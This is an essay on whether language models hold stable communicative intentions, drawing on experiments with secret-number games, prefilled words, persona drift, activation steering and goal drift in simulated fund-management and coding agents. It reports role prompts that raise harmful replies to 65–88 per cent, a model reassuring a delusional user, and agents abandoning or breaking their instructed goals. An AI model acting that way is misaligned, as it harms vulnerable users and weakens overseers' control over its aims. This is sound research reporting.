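The chatbot that wrote "I would leave that one alone" might have written "Don't eat it" on another trial. The wording differs, but anyone who meant something by either reply would have been giving the same warning. On a third trial it might have written that the mushroom looks like a death cap, and on a fourth that it looks like a destroying angel. The content now differs, and one identification must be wrong, but both replies would serve to stop the walker from eating the mushroom. If it wrote on a fifth trial that the mushroom was good to eat, the purpose would have changed as well.

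People's replies would presumably vary too if we could repeat the same moment. The woman at dinner who said "Could you pass the salt?" might have said "Is there any salt?" instead. That difference would not be evidence against her having wanted the salt and asked for it. The eight Feynman replies with "New York City" vary in the same way, because Queens is part of New York City and both versions tell the reader where he was born.

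If the identification of the mushroom changes from trial to trial, then no intention to make the walker believe that it is a death cap was settled when the reply began. But on Bratman's account plans are partial, so someone can decide to warn a walker before she has decided what to tell him. An intention to warn could therefore have been settled even if the content of the warning varies, but not if some replies encourage the walker instead.

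Millière and Buckner's remark about sampling does not distinguish between these cases. Assessing it would require running a prompt many times, sorting the replies by purpose and seeing how often the purpose changes. The result would depend heavily on the prompt. A request for directions to the station would probably get directions nearly every time, while "write something" might get a poem, a joke or a question.

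### Does chance pick the means or the end?

If the purpose does change between trials, it could do so in two ways, with different implications for a single reply.

Random sampling might determine only the *means*. In that case, the network is already in a state that favours a warning, and sampling decides whether the reply starts with "Don't" or "I would". Sampling might instead determine the *end*. In that case, the network favours neither a warning nor a recipe before sampling, and the first token determines which one the reply becomes.

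To test whether random sampling determines a reply's purpose or only the means of achieving it, one can stop the reply at some point and have the model finish it many times. If sampling determines only the means, nearly all the continuations will have the same purpose, even when the reply is stopped before its first word. If sampling determines the purpose, the continuations will have mixed purposes before the decisive token and nearly uniform ones after it. In an invented example, 60 per cent of the continuations might be warnings when the reply is stopped before the first word, and 99 per cent when it is stopped after the word "Don't".

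As Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, the text so far determines a language model's state, so two runs with the same text are in the same state. (Rounding differences are too small to matter here.) The test works because of this feature, which has no human counterpart. If random sampling leads one of two such runs to a warning and the other to a recipe, the state they shared cannot have been a settled intention to warn or to encourage.

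Even then, there might be an intention later in the reply. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants really intends to go to the chosen one, but that intention begins only after the toss. Likewise, if "Don't" settled that the reply would be a warning, an intention to warn might guide the rest of the sentence, but it can't have been the reason for writing "Don't".

### Keeping a secret

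Much of the evidence on this question comes from parlour games. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) discuss twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a chatbot agrees to think of an object and answers several questions before the human player gives up and asks what it was. The chatbot names an object that fits its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues say that if the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name an entirely different object that also fits. A person who had thought of an object at the start could not honestly do this. They conclude that the model never commits to an object and only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. They used the game to illustrate their view of chatbots as playing roles, and did not measure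 how often the object changes.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, devised a test that doesn't rely on asking the model what it chose. They told 17 models to think of a whole number between 1 and 10 without revealing it, supplied a reply confirming that the model had done so, and then asked, "Is the number you're thinking of 1?" In other trials they asked about 2, 3 and so on, with 200 trials for each number. An honest player with a number in mind will say yes to that number and no to the others. Whatever numbers it tends to choose, its chances of saying yes should therefore satisfy

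Σ_i P(yes | "Is it i?") = Σ_i P(the number is i) = 1

For GPT-4.1 and several other models, the sum was 0, meaning they denied every number from 1 to 10. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64, and the largest Llama 3.1 model 1.195. One version of GPT-4o came close to the correct value with 1.085, but this looks like luck, because its sum rose to 2.18 when Huang and colleagues changed the range to 1–3 and fell to 0.08 when they changed it to 1–20.

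They also varied the temperature for this version of GPT-4o. The model answered yes to the number 7 in about 60 per cent of trials at a temperature of 1, and in about 90 per cent at 0.1. Temperature affects only the sampling, and the program had not yet sampled anything from the model when the question was asked, because the researchers had supplied the earlier reply. So although the model looks much more like a player who has picked 7 and is sticking to it at the lower temperature, 7 was just the number it was most likely to accept.

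In another game, Huang and colleagues had models think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and answered all 250 consistently in 13.5 per cent of trials. They attributed this to the lack of a lasting hidden choice. But when they told the model at every step which object it was supposed to have in mind and gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 trials. So a good part of the failure must come from mistakes in comparing objects, which would cause contradictions even if the model had a stable choice.

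Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tried to track a model's secret choice during a guessing game. They gave the model a list of ten numbers, or ten things of various kinds, and told it to choose one secretly. A second model asked yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and used the copy to ask for the chosen item's position in the list, so that the question didn't disturb the game. Depending on the model, the answer changed at least once in 94 to 100 per cent of games. With numbers, GPT-4o's answer changed on 43 per cent of turns, although another model that checked GPT-4o's replies to the guesser found no contradictions.

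Luo and colleagues ran most of the answering models at temperature 0, so the random draw can't explain these changes. The model's state differed at each turn because the conversation had grown. They describe the changes as drift from an original choice, but Shkolnikov thinks there was no such choice. He told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Up to that point, every run of a model had the same text and therefore the same state. When he then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten, so no run can have contained a choice of its own before the question.

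He compared this with games in which the text stated the choice in a line such as "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability, and the drift that Luo and colleagues had reported almost disappeared. In a third version, the program drew a choice at random and put it into the text. Later answers matched that choice in about 99 per cent of continuations. So for arbitrary choices like these, chance determines the goal, and the models stick to it once it is in the text. Shkolnikov works independently and has tested only two fairly small models in this way, but his point about shared states applies to any model that starts from the same text.

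If a choice lasts only when it is in the text, a model should do much better when it can write the choice down where the other player can't see it. Shanahan and colleagues had already suggested this remedy in a footnote. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested it with four open models that use a chain of thought. Chat services commonly discard this reasoning after each turn, so a word picked while reasoning is gone by the next guess. The researchers stopped each game after four turns and made several copies of it. In one copy, they asked for the secret word. In the others, they asked whether it was a particular candidate that fitted the letters on the board. A model passed if it said yes to the word it had revealed and no to the rest. They ran 50 games for each model and set-up.

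| Set-up | Hangman, games passed | Diagnosis game, games passed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning discarded after each turn | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Reasoning kept but hidden from the player | 82–98% | 16–82% |

In the diagnosis game, the model plays a patient with a particular illness, and the other player asks about symptoms. Keeping the reasoning helped less in this game, and one model passed only 16 per cent of the games even when it kept its reasoning. Short private notes often worked about as well as the full reasoning. With the best method of keeping notes, one model passed all 50 games of Hangman.

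Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no model restricted to the public conversation can both keep more than one secret word possible and answer consistently. Suppose that "jazz" and "fuzz" both fit the board and the player guesses J. The right answer is yes if the secret is "jazz" and no if it is "fuzz". But the public text is the same in both cases, so the model is equally likely to answer yes in each, and that probability can't be right for both.

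The proof assumes that the secret can differ between games with the same public text. A model whose weights always led it to "jazz" would pass without any private memory, because it could reach the same word at every turn. Ordinary replies are usually like this exception. Nothing in the instruction to pick a number favours 3 over 8, but a description of white gills and a swollen base gives a well-informed adviser good reason to warn the walker. A network could derive the aim of warning him from that description at every token, whatever words the program happened to draw. Failing to keep a secret number is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a stable aim in a reply like this one.

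A follower of Bratman might object that repeatedly arriving at the same aim is different from keeping it. The basketball player who intends to play at four has stopped weighing her options, whereas the network would in effect weigh them again at each token and keep getting the same result. But the network doesn't have to start from scratch each time, because attention lets it use the activations it computed for earlier tokens, which stay the same as the reply grows. If those activations represent an aim, it remains available until the end of the reply. Experiments would have to establish whether models use these earlier states.

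### Disowning a word

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, approached this question by inserting words into a model's reply. Developers can write part of a reply themselves, which is called *prefilling*, and the model then continues as if the program had drawn those tokens. Suppose, to invent an example, that a user asks for a word connected with the sea, a researcher fills in "ladder" as the answer, and the user then asks whether the model meant to say that. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026, first published in October 2025) reports that a model typically disowned an out-of-place word of this kind. When Lindsey changed the activations at positions *before* the word, inserting a pattern that represented the word's concept, the model tended to accept the word as one it had meant.

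The text was the same in both cases, so the oddness of the word can't explain the difference. The model's answer depended on whether its earlier activations matched the word. This is some evidence that chance picks the means, since it suggests that the network can have a state that favours a word before the word appears, and can consult that state afterwards. (Evidence that models prepare a rhyme several words ahead points the same way.)

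Lindsey claims only that some models can do such things in certain scenarios. The experiment concerns the choice of a single word, not an effect on an audience. A concept can also be active without an intention to use the word. If someone is told not to mention elephants, the concept will be active in her mind, but she doesn't intend to say "elephant".

It is also unclear what the model detects. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated a different experiment from Lindsey's paper, which tests whether a model can detect a concept that researchers have inserted into its activations. The large open models they used could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and they tended to name common, concrete concepts that hadn't been inserted. Something similar could happen with prefilled words.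 A model might disown "ladder" because the word clashes with its earlier state, and accept it once the insertion removes the clash, without identifying what it had been going to say.

Since the text determines the state, a model also can't distinguish a prefilled word from the same word drawn by chance. If the program itself had drawn "ladder", on a one-in-a-thousand chance, the activations would be the same, and the model should disown the word just as readily. Some false replies can be described in the same way. Shkolnikov showed his two models an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether there were more than five. Where the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one answer in five was false, including cases where the model had given the true answer the higher score. A "No" of this kind is more like a slip of the tongue than a lie. People's slips also fail to express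 what they intended, but we don't conclude from this that they had no intention.

Human speakers do not always know what they have just said. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, had volunteers do the Stroop task, in which they named the colour a word was printed in when the word itself could name a different colour. The volunteers heard their own voices over headphones, and on some trials the researchers secretly replaced the colour word a volunteer had just said with a different one in the volunteer's own voice. When the timing was right, the volunteers failed to notice about two thirds of the replacements, and they often accepted the inserted word as what they had said.

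In *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, a reply to critics, Lind and colleagues (2015) explain that they meant the experiment to decide between two theories of speech. In one, a speaker has a clear message in mind before she speaks and checks what she hears against it. In the other, which they take their results to support, she works out what she has said partly by listening to herself. If they are right, people's sense of having meant a word depends partly on inference after the fact, and it would be unfair to require more of a model.

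The volunteers may still have had an intention before they spoke. They had looked at a colour and named it, presumably because they meant to, and the replacement came afterwards. At most, the results show that their intention was too weak, or too hard to consult, to overrule what they heard. The comparison with Lindsey's experiment is also uneven. His model usually disowned the inserted word, while the volunteers usually didn't notice theirs, but the model got a word that didn't fit and the volunteers heard the name of a colour, as they expected. A closer comparison would prefill a plausible answer that the model had scored second highest. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rely on What They Hear to Know What They're Saying* reports that Lind expects people to accept even more substitutions in conversation, because it is less constrained than naming colours. The 2014 experiment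 did not test this.

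## Stability across prompts and conversations: steering, drift and who the speaker is

Suppose a chatbot warns a walker not to eat a certain mushroom, but recommends it in another conversation where the prompt asks it to play a reckless forager. Millière and Buckner treat such changes, like the one between their bird scientist and their conspiracy theorist, as evidence that models lack communicative intentions. But a speaker has gone back on what it said only if the same speaker gave both answers, and it isn't obvious who or what the speaker is here.

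### Network, conversation or character

One candidate for the speaker is the trained network, the fixed set of weights that a company runs for all its users. If the network had a stable intention to communicate that a certain mushroom is dangerous, that intention would have to show up in every conversation about the mushroom, whatever the prompt. Opposite answers under two prompts would therefore show that the network has no such intention. It might still have a much more general aim, such as playing Frankish's chat game.

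Another candidate for the speaker is the *conversation instance*, one run of the model on one continuing conversation. Its intention to warn the walker would only have to last as long as there was a reason to warn him. Opposite answers in two conversations would then come from two speakers, as when two mushroom experts disagree, and would not be a failure of stability. An instance would fail the test if it warned the walker and a few turns later told him to eat the mushroom, although nothing relevant had changed.

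The speaker might also be the *persona*, the character that the replies present. The default assistant appears in millions of conversations, and a single conversation can contain several characters. The assistant would be inconsistent if it warned one walker and encouraged another who gave the same description, but not if the reckless forager did the encouraging. If we posited a new persona whenever an answer changed, no persona could ever fail the test. We therefore have to identify the persona by something other than the answer in dispute, such as the prompt's description of it or a measurement inside the network.

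### Andreas on inferred authors

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Jacob Andreas (2022) denies that a network trained on many people's writing has beliefs or communicative intentions as a whole. But he claims that within a given text, a model sometimes infers an approximate, partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's likely writer. This representation, he argues, then affects the continuation in the way a writer's state of mind affects what she writes.

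Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has one author and lists ten things that the author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles with no author labels. Of the articles it then generated, 31 per cent fitted the first kind of author, 33 per cent the second, and 36 per cent only the third. A simple program could identify the kind of author from the network's activations halfway through an article with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first kind of author, it generated that author's kind of article 89 per cent of the time.

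The encyclopedia as a whole is full of contradictions, and so is the network's output, but most articles are consistent. A reader who looked only at the output as a whole would conclude that nobody with coherent beliefs wrote it, and would miss the coherence within individual articles.

Andreas also cites a 2017 experiment with real text, in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They found a single unit whose activation indicated with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was favourable. When they held the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. Representationalists ask for this kind of intervention, but it controlled an attitude towards a product, which is very different from an intention that a reader recognise an intention.

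An obvious objection is that representing someone's intention is different from having it. A detective may work out what a poisoner intends without intending to poison anyone. Andreas's second claim partly answers this objection, because the network's representation shapes what it writes, whereas the detective's doesn't lead her to act as the poisoner would. But a novelist is a closer comparison, because her idea of what a poisoner wants determines every line of his dialogue without her sharing his intention.

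### Playing a character or being one

Shanahan and colleagues develop something like the novelist comparison. They call the model, together with the sampling procedure, a *simulator*, and the characters it can produce *simulacra*. On their view, the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own. A character can appear to have them, but there is no literal intention behind what it says. When a user gets a chatbot to make threats, he has brought out another character, and the threats don't reveal the network's real agenda because it has none. They add that the model doesn't settle on one character at the start. The text so far fits many characters, and each new sentence rules some out.

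Their argument is about *base models*, which have had no post-training, and they say it is unclear how well it applies to models that have. Post-training makes one character the default in every conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks this makes a difference. The post *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes him as saying that Anthropic's model Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". Lindsey asked in reply what the model is doing when it continues a transcript in which John F. Kennedy gives his date of birth. It would be odd to say that the model realises Kennedy, but it seems to produce Kennedy's lines in much the same way as the assistant's.

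Chalmers could point out that the assistant's dispositions are in the weights and return in the next conversation, while Kennedy lasts only as long as the transcript. This difference is real but may be one of degree. Dung and Thormann (2026) complain that researchers use the vocabulary of role play in different and possibly contradictory ways, and the dispute between Chalmers and Lindsey may partly reflect this.

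### Chalmers's threads

According to the Simons Foundation's abstract of Chalmers's talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, we talk to "quasi-agents" tied to the memory of a particular conversation. In the paper of the same name, which Congdon (2025) quotes and summarises in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers rejects the weights as what we talk to, because they are only numbers until a computer runs them. He also rejects the computer, because a service may process many conversations on one machine and move a conversation between machines from one turn to the next. Even the model can change partway through a conversation without the user seeming to lose the partner he was talking to.

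The remaining candidate is the *thread*, a series of running copies of a model in which each copy receives the previous one's conversation, including the latest message and reply, as its context. Chalmers compares the question of who the speaker is with disputes about personal identity. Some philosophers hold that a person continues as long as the body does, and others hold that memory and psychology have to continue. Chalmers leans towards the psychological view for both people and AI.

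Chalmers claims only that threads have *quasi-beliefs*, not beliefs in the full sense. A system has a quasi-belief if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Interpretationists say that meeting this condition is enough for real belief, but Chalmers's definition leaves that claim out. He admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has them.

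Congdon thinks a conversation thread is less unified than it seems. If a user tells the model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse at once. If he tells it to act as a program that outputs only code, the conversational partner disappears, though the conversation history continues. Congdon concludes that something a single prompt can invert is better described as a highly context-dependent prediction than as a psychological state.

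For communicative intentions, the thread still seems to me the wrong thing to give up.

 

An intention to warn this walker has to last for a reply or a short exchange, and the thread contains what he has said and what the model has told him. The persona describes what kind of speaker the thread has and can change, as a person's manner can. Some services save notes from one conversation and insert them into the next, which blurs the boundary between threads because the later one then has part of the earlier one's memory.

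### How firmly a model stays the assistant

According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of conversation with itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) explains that Li and colleagues suspected the model paid less attention to the opening instructions as the conversation grew.

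Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked inside the network for the default assistant. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average activations in each role. They did the same for the model answering as itself. The *assistant axis* is the difference between the two:

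v = (average activations as the assistant) − (average activations over all the other roles)

The product ⟨h, v⟩, where h stands for the activations during a reply, indicates how far the reply lies towards the assistant's end of the axis. To check whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues pushed the activations along it. When prompted to be a debugger, Qwen normally still gave its name as Qwen. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant's end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

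They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to the assistant's end when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature.

A reply's position on the axis seems to depend mostly on what the user has just said, rather than shifting slowly as the word "drift" suggests. The content of the user's latest message accounted for between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. However, what the user says also depends on how the conversation has gone. In one case, Qwen began in the role of a broker who helps with insider trading. A series of ordinary how-to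 questions brought it back to the assistant's range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the trials.

A shift along the axis need not change what a speaker is trying to get across. A doctor may want a grieving patient and a colleague to understand the same diagnosis, even though she talks to them differently. But in some of the conversations the aim also changed. When a simulated user told Qwen about his theory of AI consciousness, Qwen at first gave hedged answers. Later he mentioned that his family was worried about him, and Qwen assured him that he was not losing touch with reality. Someone who had been trying to give him a balanced picture would have had more reason for caution at that point.

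Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation with the same user messages while preventing the activations from moving too far from the assistant's end. They did this with the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and a reply is at 3, the rule adds 2v and moves it to 5. A reply at 6 stays where it is. With this limit in place, Qwen stayed cautious and did not encourage the delusion. The network's state, then, and not only the user's messages, made a difference to which aim the replies served. None of the three models was among the most capable of its time, and none reasoned before answering.

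Longer sessions can also produce drift in coding, where Lu and colleagues saw little of it. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations on records of long coding sessions and found that some models drifted substantially, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Condensing the history to save space did not reliably undo the drift. In most of these tests, a model continued a session that another model had written, so the results do not show how far each model would drift in a session of its own.

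### Holding an aim under pressure

A change of tone is a fairly indirect sign of a change of aim. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured aims more directly by having models run a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and each stock served one goal or the other. Over 30 simulated quarters, the models received news and emails that favoured the opposite goal but contained no order to change goals. Arike and colleagues scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (the most possible) by comparing each model's purchases with those it made without pressure.

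The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt simply stated the goal, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for maximising profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for cutting emissions. A more emphatic prompt, which called the goal the model's "one and only goal", reduced drift significantly in every case.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and a similarly emphatic prompt. They scored the portfolio at each step as

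drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (G − M) / T

where G is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M the money in the others, and T the total. An agent with 80 per cent of its money in the right stocks and 20 per cent in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Apart from minor fluctuations, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored 0 over the 30 steps. Of the models tested, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted.

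Menon and colleagues then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted, and had a newer model take over for the next ten. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning kept drifting, although neither had drifted when running the fund alone. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when allowed to reason first, typically identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. In a second simulation, which involved ordering an emergency room queue, most models recovered much better.

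This experiment resembles Chalmers's case of a model that changes in the middle of a conversation. On his account, the thread continues after the change. In the experiment, whether the thread's aim also continued depended on which model took over. Qwen3-235B mostly continued with what the record contained, while GPT-5.1 went back to the instruction. A thread's aims therefore depend on both its text and the model's weights.

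### Employees and actors

People also say opposite things on instruction. A council's press officer may defend a new bypass in March and, after an election, criticise it in June. She wants her audience to believe her both times, and nobody would conclude from the change that she had no communicative intentions. Opposite statements don't always involve a change of aim, either. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a dishonest car dealer who deceives one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, because each buyer knows something different. He tells both lies for the same reason, to overcharge people.

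By contrast, an actor who plays a quack and recommends mercury to another character doesn't intend anyone in the theatre to take it. She does intend to perform the play, and this explains her words just as well as the press officer's job explains hers. So the fact that a prompt can change what a model says doesn't show whether the model means what it says each time, is performing, or has no intention at all.

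The press officer and the actor both have aims that did not come from their instructions, and these aims limit what they will do. If the council told the press officer to announce that poisoned tap water was safe, she might refuse. If the theatre caught fire, the actor would stop playing a quack and tell people to leave. One can therefore ask whether a model has limits that stay in place when its role changes.

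Lu and colleagues' three models did badly by this standard. When the researchers asked harmful questions directly, between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent of the replies were harmful, compared with between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent when a prompt first gave the model a role likely to go along with such requests. An actor playing a bomb-maker does not give the audience working instructions, but here the role seems to have displaced the assistant's aims rather than being a part the assistant was playing.

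Other results suggest that models bring aims of their own to a task. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents instructions that conflicted with values such as privacy and security. The agents broke the instructions more and more often when comments in their environment appealed to those values. GPT-5 mini moved furthest towards the safety-related values, while Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from privacy. Arike and colleagues likewise found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or harm avoidance, which developers reinforce in post-training. An agent that drifts from its prompt in this way may be returning to an aim it already had from training.

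The emergency-room simulation is a less comfortable example. The prompt told models to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and messages about dying patients urged them to go by medical need. Most of the newer models stuck to the instruction. Menon and colleagues count this as resistance to drift, and by their measure it is. A nurse who behaved in the same way would have a stable intention too, but we might wish she had reconsidered. (The models may have treated the patients as fictional, which they were.)

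### Revising an aim and having it replaced

On Bratman's account, a stable intention can still change for a good reason. If the adviser stops warning the walker because he has thrown the mushroom away, she *revises* her intention, since what she has learned bears on it. An input *replaces* an intention if it substitutes a different aim without giving any reason that bears on the first one. Hypnotising the adviser into praising the mushroom, for example, would replace her intention to warn.

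A single change of behaviour can look the same either way, so the two can be told apart only by varying the input and seeing which variations change the behaviour. For the mushroom, an experiment might go as follows.

| Text added after the first warning | If the aim responds to reasons | If the input replaces the aim |
|---|---|---|
| A long passage about the weather | The model still warns if asked again | The warning may disappear |
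| "I've thrown it away" | It stops warning | It may carry on |
| "Talk like a pirate" | A pirate gives the warning | The pirate may recommend the mushroom |
| Inserted replies that praise the mushroom | It corrects them | It goes on praising |

A simple measure would be the difference

D = P(warns | irrelevant text) − P(warns | told that the mushroom is gone)

If a model warned in 98 of 100 trials after the passage about the weather and in 5 of 100 after the message that the walker had thrown the mushroom away, D would be 0.93. A model that always warned would score 0, and so would one that dropped the subject after any interruption. The irrelevant text should be as long as the relevant text and use similar words, such as "I've thrown my old boots away", so that the model can't score well by reacting to "thrown away". A high score would still be compatible with Andreas's novelist, since a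 good portrayal of a sensible adviser would also respond to reasons. But it would count against the idea that the latest input simply determines what the model says.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design, though with investments rather than warnings. Arike and colleagues gave their agents a temporary aim, such as making money until the fund reached a certain size, and told them to then sell the profitable stocks and cut emissions. The agents had to check for themselves whether the fund had reached that size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks afterwards in 240 runs, even after pursuing the temporary aim for 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens. It dropped the aim once it had achieved it, as Cohen and Levesque's definition requires. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. However, the prompt had specified when to switch, so Claude's success shows that it could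 follow a conditional instruction over a long period, but not that it worked out for itself why the temporary aim no longer served a purpose.

To test whether length alone caused the failures, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was then much lower on nearly every measure. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports a similar result for Vending-Bench, where agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model broke down in some runs, but the breakdowns had no clear connection to how full the context window was.

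When Arike and colleagues instead replaced the agent's earlier actions with meaningless strings, drift rose with the number of strings. They took this as a sign that agents copy their own past behaviour, but called the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, an agent's accumulated record of past actions threatens its aim more than the latest input does. People have similar habits. Someone who has driven to the office every weekday for years may start driving there on a Saturday when she meant to go to the beach.

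Menon and colleagues came closest to testing outright replacement. They had a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the original system prompt to ask for low emissions and let it continue for ten more. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did the same when it could reason first, but without reasoning it consistently stayed with profit, as did Qwen3-235B.

The edit removed the old instruction, so nothing in the text showed that the model's orders had changed. The text contained an instruction to cut emissions, followed by 15 quarters in which the model had apparently ignored it. A model that switched may have been correcting an apparent mistake, and one that carried on may have been copying its past actions, so it would be a mistake to call the first group fickle and the second stable. To observe a revision, the researchers would have to leave the old instruction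 in place and add a message explaining why the fund had changed its policy. They could then compare the effect of that message with that of an equally long one giving an explanation unrelated to the fund.

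## Hierarchy within a reply: planning ahead inside the network

In the investment experiments, the prompt stated the goal, and the models could draw on that sentence at every step. Within a single reply, there is often no such sentence. When Millière and Buckner's professor explains an objection to utilitarianism, she picks an example because it will help her students, and starts a sentence because it leads to the example. Something similar could happen in a language model. Although it produces its reply one token at a time, the network could represent words that the reply hasn't reached, and those representations could influence the words leading up to them.

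### Finding a state and changing it

Researchers call the simple programs that they train to read information off a network's activations *probes*. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had open models complete rhyming couplets. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright", for example, a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night". They recorded the activations h at the line break, before the second line began, and trained a probe of the form

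f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

to predict the word on which the second line would end. (W and b are numbers that the training adjusts.) They trained it on 1,000 couplets and tested it on 200 others. If the probe does well on these, the activations at the line break contain information about the end of the line.

The network may not use this information. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe could probably predict many future tokens of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, though this takes no planning. In a couplet, information about the word "fright" may reach the line break through attention even if nothing later depends on it being there.

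To test whether the network uses the information in its activations, researchers alter them. They can set some activations to zero, add a vector to them (*steering*), or replace them with activations from another run (*patching*). Millière and Buckner discuss evidence of this kind in much of their second 2024 paper. Ma and Rui ran the same prompt with "fear" in place of "fright" and copied activations from that run into the original one. If the second line then ends in "appear", the copied state can determine the rhyme. Ma and Rui acknowledge that a state might affect the output when inserted even if the network normally ignores it.

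Hanna and Ameisen call it *forward planning* when a representation causes a model to produce a certain word later on, and *backward planning* when it also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for that one. Hierarchy requires backward planning, because without it the earlier words aren't means to the later one. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would presumably write "is" whatever the capital was called, so this would be forward planning without backward planning.

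### A task in a vector

Given the list "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a language model will usually continue with "down" without being told to produce opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the internal state that carries the task from the examples to the answer. They focused on *attention heads*, the parts of the network that move information from one position in the text to another, and worked in four steps.

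1. They ran a model on many lists for the same task and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers, so that "big" might stand next to "old" and the list no longer showed what to do.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled lists, replaced one head's output with its average from the intact lists, and measured how much this helped:

   effect of head a = P(right answer | shuffled list, a replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled list)

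4. They did this for every head and many tasks, picked the heads with the largest average effect, and added together those heads' averages for one task. The sum is that task's *function vector*.

For GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads, they used ten. They then gave the model a single word with no examples and added the function vector to its activations about a third of the way through the layers. Over six tasks, including opposites, past tenses and French translations, GPT-J's average accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent. The largest Llama 2 model went from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. (Todd and colleagues counted only words that the models got right when they had ten examples.)

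The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of x, I usually", GPT-J never produced the opposite of x without the vector for opposites, but it did so in 61 per cent of cases with the vector added. With the vector, it produced the opposite in 53 per cent of cases even after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", which should lead to a synonym. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) notes that a second team, Hendel and colleagues, discovered such vectors at about the same time. The paper uses the same ranking method on 37 tasks.

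A function vector resembles an abstract intention because it specifies a task without specifying a particular word. Someone who intends to give the opposite of whatever she hears next has chosen the task before knowing which word she will say. Similarly, the same vector leads to "down" after "up" and to "rare" after "common". The vector doesn't seem to contain the answers, since adding it in the last layers has little effect, which suggests that the model needs further layers to compute the answer. Todd and colleagues also found that a vector often favours the kind of word the task requires, but that a vector rebuilt from those words alone doesn't make the model perform the task.

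The task and the word that carries it out are two levels, but the vector might represent what kind of list this is rather than what to do with it. If you convinced a contestant that a quiz was about opposites, she would answer with opposites because of that belief. Inserting a belief could therefore have the same effect on the next word as inserting an intention.

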